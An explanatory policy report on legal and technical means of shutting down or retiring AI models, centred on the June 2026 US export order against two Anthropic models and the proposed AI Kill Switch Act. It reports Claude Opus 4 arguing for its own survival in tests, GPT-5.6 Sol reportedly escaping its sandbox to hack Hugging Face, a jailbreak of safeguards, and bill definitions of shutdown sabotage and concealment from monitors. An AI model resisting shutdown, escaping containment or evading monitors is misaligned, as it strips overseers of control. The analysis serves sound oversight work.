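# How to enforce the mandatory shutdown or retirement of AI systems across competing developers

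## What shutting down or retiring an AI system involves

Shutting down an AI system means stopping the computers that run it from answering requests, either temporarily or permanently. Companies do this routinely, usually to make room for a newer product. Governments have started to do it too. In June 2026, a US order on national-security grounds led the developer Anthropic to disable two of its models for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A shutdown order is a binding instruction from a public authority to suspend, withdraw or retire a system. It can require anything from a pause of a few days to the destruction of the model, and the effect depends largely on who holds a copy.

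### Models, weights and copies

An AI product runs on a model, which consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly developers should release advanced models, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Developers produce the weights by training the model. For a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The finished weights are stored as computer files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference.

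A shutdown order has to specify whether it covers a model, a system that uses the model, or, as is often necessary, both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters and web access. An order against only GPT-5 would leave ChatGPT running on its other models, while an order against only ChatGPT would leave GPT-5 available to every outside company that had built a product on it.

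Who can shut down a model depends on where its weights are stored. A hosted model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. The developer can therefore cut off all users on its own.

Retiring a model is more complicated when a customer or a cloud company runs it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its public list of retirement dates, covers only the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon sets its own schedule for its Bedrock service, and Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages on its cloud, so a model can be retired on one platform while still on sale on another. A shutdown order would have to bind those companies too, or require the developer to make them comply.

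An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can stop offering the files, but that does nothing to the copies other people already hold.

### From slowing a model to deleting it

An authority can reduce a danger without fully shutting down an AI system. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, groups the milder options into limits on who may use a model, how often they may use it, what the model can do and what it may be used for, with full shutdown as the last resort. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 and that is not law, contains a similar graduated scale. The table lists the main actions in order of severity.

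| Action | What it stops | What continues | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Heavy use, through caps on requests, users or computing power | Ordinary use | Yes, by changing a setting |
| Disable one capability | One function, such as web browsing or autonomous action | Everything else | Yes |
| Suspend | All access for a time | Storage of the weights | Yes |
| Withdraw | Supply to the market | The developer's own internal use, unless the order covers it | Yes, if the authority readmits the model |
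| Retire, weights kept | All use, for good | Storage under lock | Technically yes; the obstacle is legal |
| Delete | Any use of the destroyed copies | Copies that others hold | No, short of training again |

Throttling is useful when the harm depends on volume, because it limits use without withdrawing the model from anyone. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical company that raises its hourly limit on requests. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and somebody uses them for a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later, after identifying the culprits.

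A developer may not be able to disable a capability reliably. It can filter dangerous answers or train the model to avoid them, but *Deployment Corrections* points out that the usual training steers a model away from an output without removing its ability to produce it. In another of the paper's scenarios, attackers bypass a company's filters faster than the company can patch them, so it eventually cuts off all access.

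A withdrawal order that only forbids supply lets developers keep running the model internally for their own research and engineering. That may be fine if the worry is misuse by customers. But if the worry is loss of control, meaning a system that pursues goals its developer and operator did not intend, in ways they cannot readily stop, then inside the developer may be the worst place for the model to keep running.

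Each step up the scale disrupts users more. A full shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model, and *Deployment Corrections* says it could cause deaths in some industries. The early precedents give little guidance because Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had come to rely on either. To limit the disruption, the U.S. House of Representatives bill also lists moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which an authority could combine with any of the other measures. Reverting to an earlier version only helps if that version lacks the fault, which may be unclear on the first day.

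### Keeping or deleting the weights

Once a model has stopped running, someone has to decide what to do with its files. Keeping them preserves evidence. An investigator who wants to know why a model hid an ability from its monitors will probably need to run that model again under controlled conditions. The House bill therefore requires a company under an order to preserve both the weights and the telemetry (the automatic records of how the system behaved).

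Keeping a system instead of deleting it also lets the authority reverse a mistaken order. *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported that access to the two Anthropic models returned on July 1, less than three weeks after the order. If the models had been deleted, there would have been nothing to restore. Replacing a deleted system would be expensive, because the House bill applies only to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, and the owner would have to spend something like that again.

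The case for deletion rests on the risks of theft and quiet reuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and it warns that some of the needed defences would take years to build. It also notes that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weights being stolen, so the evidence for this plausible danger is limited to what attackers could do.

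Even if no attacker obtains a retired model, its owner can run it again using the saved files and spare computers, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. Deleting the files prevents this only if every backup is deleted too. Deletion also does not remove what other models have already learned through distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

Deleting a model's weights is the only shutdown measure that cannot be undone, which is a good reason to leave it until investigators have what they need and the owner has run out of appeals. Until then, the main decision is who holds the weights and who can detect whether someone is running them. The case for deletion is strongest where a stolen copy could do great harm and where the owner has already shown that it will not keep the model off.

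### How companies retire models for their own reasons

Nearly all practical experience with retiring models comes from companies withdrawing old products, mostly to save money. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. Anthropic first marks a model as deprecated, which means that it still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI promises developers six months' notice for its generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement.

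Even so, retiring a model can go badly. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model again, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). It did so on February 13 and did not bring the model back.

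The protests continued anyway. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts, and used a language model to help sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with the model, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. The sample came from the campaign's own hashtag and averaged about ten posts per account, so it shows what committed supporters wanted but can't be used to estimate how many users cared. Some of the complaints were practical. One user in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), another study of the backlash, called the loss of the model without notice "a huge blow to business".

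A petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures by October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. A coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group had asked OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. Publishing the weights would be more awkward for a regulator, because not even OpenAI could then retire the model.

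OpenAI's February retirement of GPT-4o applied to ChatGPT but not to the API, where the last general-purpose versions are scheduled to shut down on January 14, 2027. Even after that, OpenAI tells developers, they may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can apply for access. If an authority ordered a "retirement" as the industry uses the word, a developer could comply and still keep the model available.

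Anthropic's commitments of November 2025 are the most extensive on what happens after a model is retired. The company promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, staff interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. Anthropic made these commitments partly because some users value particular models and researchers want to study old ones. The company also thinks it possible, though speculative, that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

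Anthropic's remaining reason for storing retired models instead of destroying them is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and it sometimes turned to harmful behaviour when the test left it no acceptable way to do so. Anthropic hopes that a model will have less reason to resist if it faces storage instead of destruction. This is not yet an established finding, but it suggests cutting off a model's access to tools before telling it, or the public, that it will be deleted.

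The promise to keep weights has no stated exception for legal orders, so an order to delete them would directly conflict with it. Mandatory retirement also differs from commercial retirement in more basic ways. The owner may not want it, and there may be hours to act instead of months. Leaving the model available on one cloud platform or to one class of customer defeats the purpose. A company retiring its own product can change its mind, as OpenAI did in August 2025, and has to satisfy only its customers, whereas under an order someone outside the company has to check that the model has been retired.

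### The steps of a mandatory retirement

The steps below are in the order they have to happen, although an appeal will often overlap with the later checks. The House bill is the example because it spells out most of the steps.

1. The trigger is the event or finding that must exist before an authority may act. The bill's triggers include loss of control, sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, and unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage.
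2. The decision has two parts: whether the trigger has occurred, and which action fits it. The bill gives both to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
3. The order tells a particular company what to do. It needs to identify the model, its versions and the places where it runs. Under the bill the action must be proportionate to the incident.
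4. Execution is the company's job. It stops the model, preserves the weights and records, warns the operators and users whom the order affects, and confirms to the Secretary that it has done so.
5. Verification means checking, without relying on the owner's word, that the company has carried out the order. The bill provides for audits, telemetry, on-site inspection and other forensic review.
6. On appeal, the company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to go to a federal appeals court.
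7. The last step is return to service or permanent retirement. The bill has no procedure for either, so a company that loses its appeal could be left holding a model it may neither use nor discard. *Deployment Corrections* offers a partial answer, a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it. If the review refuses, the authority still has to choose between locked storage and deletion.

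## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first government intervention to suspend general access to an AI model. The department acted under export law, which has no procedure for retiring a model, so officials improvised most of the steps that a shutdown regime would set out in advance.

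### From launch to return

Anthropic had released the two products three days earlier, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The safety of the public release therefore depended largely on whether anyone could find a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets past its safeguards.

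Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its compute providers, found one. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon shared a report with administration officials. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. The letter came at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

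The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. It did not order a shutdown, but the requirement took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone. American customers lost access to models they could still legally use. Anthropic's American staff could have kept running both models internally without breaking the order.

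Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense only because the government had approved each organisation that would get it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

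By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that Fable 5 hands blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The change also means more harmless coding requests get blocked. So the full suspension ended in a restriction on one narrow function, which an authority with graduated powers could have asked for first. That authority would still have had to decide whether Fable 5 could keep running while Anthropic built the classifier.

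### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how much the bypass exposed and what happened in the hours before the letter.

Most of the government's account came from David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, who posted it on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the jailbreak bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" when he refused. Other officials seem to have objected to the company's attitude about as much as to the flaw. A source familiar with the government's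 thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

A China-linked group was also suspected of having already used the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down …* (Nolan, 2026) traces this to a report by the news outlet Semafor, which could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

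Anthropic's June 12 statement described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. On June 30, the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

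These were the company's own tests, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, though it is unclear how many had seen the report.

The comparison with rival models doesn't fully address the government's worry, because it covers only what the jailbreak had produced so far. Officials were worried that the safeguards were holding back more dangerous capabilities, which a skilled attacker might reach after a month of work on the same technique. Settling the matter would have required testing whether the technique could be extended to attacks that only a Mythos-class model can carry out. Anthropic says that the jailbreak exposed no such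 capability and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful tasks.

The government says it did its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought better of the original safeguards than the order suggests.

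Anthropic did not respond to the alleged refusal in either statement. Amodei reportedly spent his calls with officials arguing that the bypass was narrow, so he probably did decline to withdraw the model when they first asked. That is compatible with the company's complaint that nobody had given it the details of the threat.

### How export law became an off switch

The legal basis starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. To act quickly, BIS can send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters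 fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Lutnick cited two powers in his letter. The first is a section of the 2018 act that covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used it before, an export control expert told Reuters in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a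 risk, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in every country.

Commerce relied on the idea of a deemed export to reach people inside the United States. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. They exempt US citizens and lawful permanent residents but cover, for example, a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco.

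This theory rests on a weak assumption, that letting someone use a model "releases" the model to them. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an exportable technology. The Biden administration issued a Commerce rule on weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration soon dropped it. Fable 5, however, is a hosted model, so its users receive only text, not the weights. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

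BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS didn't already have it.

Commerce could reply that foreign users might extract some of the technology through distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, answers this with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude the runnable version from deemed exports. Rozenshtein raises a second possible reply, that some of the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology, because the definition covers information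 necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. However, the order names the two models as a whole and does not specify any kind of answer.

 

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept serving its foreign customers. But Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and few companies would risk prison for their executives to test that reading.

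No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but the case ended after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by the company's law firm, Spencer Fane. Commerce can therefore use the same theory again.

Even if the theory is sound, export control is an odd tool for shutting down a model, because it regulates who receives a technology and has little to do with what the technology does. It can't stop an American from misusing a model, or a developer from running a dangerous one on its own servers. The June order shut the models down entirely only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer that builds such a check could comply with a future order by blocking foreign users and continuing to serve Americans.

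### What the process lacked

Developers had no published standard for what would trigger such an order. Lutnick wrote about military intelligence and did not mention cybersecurity, while other officials talked about the jailbreak. After the order, one official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, but did not define that level. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that fully resists jailbreaks. If so, using a jailbreak alone as the trigger would take every model off the market.

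A workable standard would need a threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be. Anthropic has since proposed a standard for severity, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first two. The proposal would give officials and developers specific criteria to debate, but the companies it would bind are writing it. It also covers only how developers should respond to a jailbreak, not when a government should take a model off the market.

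Anthropic also had no proper hearing. It had some hours of phone calls, then a 90-minute deadline, then a letter without specifics. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters don't need their sign-off. Afterwards the company could apply for a licence through a BIS web portal or go to court. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, it could at least have asked for reconsideration on a fixed timetable. Lieu and three other House members, two from each party in total, put twelve questions to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the developer had seen the factual basis for the order and had a chance to fix the problem first.

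They also asked whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard. GPT-5.5 and the other models that reproduced Amazon's results stayed on sale. The administration said that none of them exceeded the bar Mythos had set, which is a coherent reason if capability is the criterion. But without published test results, outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was based on that reason or on a grudge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that a federal judge later struck down the designation. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

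The letter set no conditions for the models' return and was to stay in force until BIS replaced it. Sacks had suggested that patching the jailbreak would be enough, but the eventual terms were broader. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick withdrew the controls based on commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short. Some of these commitments may be good policy, but Anthropic was bargaining over unreleased models to get back two it had already released. Published criteria for return would have limited what officials could ask for.

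### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

The government was already developing a process for reviewing frontier models. On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to help the government choose those partners. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

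The framework contains no power to stop a release or recall a model. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. However, it preserves agencies' existing legal authority, so Commerce could impose a licence requirement under export law ten days later without contradicting the order.

In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied, starting on June 26 with around 20 organisations, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this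 kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch. The delay was much gentler than the order Anthropic faced, since nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6 that could break, and it was even less formal. A source told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model, while a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". Lutnick, however, had written on X that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

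At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June executive order. A developer that declines the voluntary review therefore risks prompting another export letter and having to challenge it in court while its model is offline.

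## Legal powers to order a shutdown, in force and proposed

The Commerce Department used an export rule in June 2026 because the United States has no law designed for shutting down a dangerous AI model. Regulators in the EU and China can take a model or an AI service off the market. Legislators in Washington and London have drafted more direct powers, but these are still proposals. The table compares the five powers whose terms are most detailed.

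| Power and status | Who orders | Trigger | Target | How permanent | Appeal | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Large commercial AI companies | No end date; weights preserved | Reconsideration petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | $20 million a day |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; no deletion | EU courts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
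| UK "last-resort" clause (government opposes it) | Secretary of State | An AI-related security failure poses a catastrophic risk | Data centres and widely used AI systems | Until the operator has reviewed and fixed the cause | High Court | Two years in prison and a fine |
| China's generative AI measures (in force) | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | AI services open to the public in mainland China | Suspension | Administrative review or court | Varies by law; up to 5% of turnover for data-protection breaches |
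| US deletion orders (in force) | Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive conduct, usually in collecting data | Models built on the data | Permanent | Federal appeals court, though companies that settle give this up | About $53,000 a day for each violation |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The official House record lists the bill, H.R. 9917, only as introduced. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian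 government networks and infrastructure.

Two size tests determine which companies the bill covers. The first is whether the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Using market prices stops a company that owns its chips from getting under the limit by reporting a lower internal cost. But if cloud prices halve, a developer could use twice as much computing before reaching the limit. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, which would give CISA a chance to correct for this.

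The second test, which requires a company to have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, has a bigger problem. Read literally, the phrase means revenue from the particular system, and a model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025. The bill would not have covered Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 until at least 2027. A court might read the phrase as covering a company's whole AI business, or CISA might fix the problem by rule, but it would be better for Congress to clarify the wording before an emergency.

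An order also needs a "covered incident", which the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines as any of the following outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
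- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The thresholds for deaths and damage apply only to the second kind. The others require no harm, and the bill's examples of loss of control include a system that alters its safety restrictions without authorisation. A coding agent that turns off a safety check to finish a job faster could therefore qualify. This breadth lets the Secretary act on a warning sign before anyone gets hurt, but it leaves the requirement that the order be proportionate to the incident as the main protection against overreaction.

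Ordinary misuse fits the definitions less well. Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to plan an attack and the model does what the group asks. The model has not sabotaged a shutdown or hidden anything. Whether it has pursued an unintended goal depends on whose intentions count, and the bill does not define "operator". If the attack kills ten people, the government might rely on the second kind of incident, but too late to prevent the attack.

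A company must comply with the Secretary's order as soon as practicable. Petitioning for reconsideration does not pause the order, so the company may also go to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no standard for how closely judges should examine the Secretary's evidence. The company could ask the court to suspend the order while it decides, but otherwise the order might remain in force for months before a ruling.

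Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. CISA must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A violation that results from a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is reasonable for a late report or a faulty log, but it could also excuse a company whose off switch fails and whose model keeps running for a month after a shutdown order, when the maximum penalty would otherwise have reached $600 million.

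The bill provides no way to retire a model permanently. The Secretary could order a shutdown with no end date, but could not order deletion. The Attorney General could ask a district court for "appropriate relief", which might include a lasting injunction, but only for a violation of the act. A company that obeyed every order would not have violated the act, even if its model was dangerous.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the bill

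According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its testing sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. The statement says the bill addresses both this breach and the June dispute over Anthropic's models, but the bill as currently worded might not apply to either.

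The first obstacle is the exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exclusion is necessary because testers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose, and they would test less if every discovery could lead to a shutdown order. The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, so CISA could argue that the test ended when GPT-5.6 Sol got out. OpenAI could reply that the episode began as "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. CISA has the better argument, since Hugging Face's computers were not part of any controlled environment. But the official deciding whether to order a shutdown would have to act before a court settled the question.

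OpenAI might also dispute that the incident was a loss of control as the bill defines it. If the model broke into Hugging Face to complete a task its testers had set, they intended the goal, though not the method. One of the bill's examples, subverting a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism", might cover a sandbox escape, but a sandbox is mainly for containment rather than monitoring or shutdown. Congress could remove most of the doubt by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment or on the systems of organisations that agreed to take part, and by counting an escape from containment as an incident in itself.

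The bill covers a company only if it makes the system available to third parties. GPT-5.6 met this condition because it was a commercial product, but if an unreleased model had carried out the same attack, the Secretary would have had no power over it. Developers usually run their newest models internally before releasing them. The bill also exempts entities that use or supply a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

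Even where the bill applies, the Secretary may hear about an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. That may be enough time to investigate a contained failure, but a model that has gained access to its own weights could copy them elsewhere much sooner. A two-stage rule would work better, with a short notice due within hours and the full report later.

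In the Anthropic case, officials feared what attackers might do with a jailbroken Fable 5, but the government did not publicly identify any covered incident that had already happened. The suspected use by a China-linked group might have counted if officials could have shown that it caused enough damage. Without such proof, the Secretary would have had no basis for an order.

Some of the bill's supporters describe a broader power than the text contains. In the statement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the government could act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" in a passage on the graduated measures companies might have to be able to take, but the Secretary can order those measures only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Extending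 this power to credible risks would close the largest gap in the bill. It would also require a standard of evidence, because almost any frontier model poses some risk that someone will consider credible.

### Other bills in Congress

*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill on September 16, 2026. The bill would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, a requirement that resembles the first half of Lieu and Moran's bill. A developer could use the mechanism to stop its own model, but a government would also need the authority to order an unwilling developer to use it.

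The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban wouldn't require an incident first, so it could in principle stop a system before it did any harm. But officials would have the difficult task of deciding when a system met the definition, possibly from tests its developer ran, and the developer would have a strong incentive to argue that it fell just short.

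Senator Josh Hawley has introduced a bipartisan bill on national security, civil liberties and labour protections. As of September 15, none of the three senators with proposals could say when they might get a vote. Stanciuc cites an Associated Press canvass of Congress, which found that members of both parties expected no action. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the AP, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called that month for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call, so industry opposition can't fully explain the delay.

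Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to have a guaranteed shutdown capability, so public opinion doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. But those voters may not support letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown, which is the more contentious half of Lieu's bill.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

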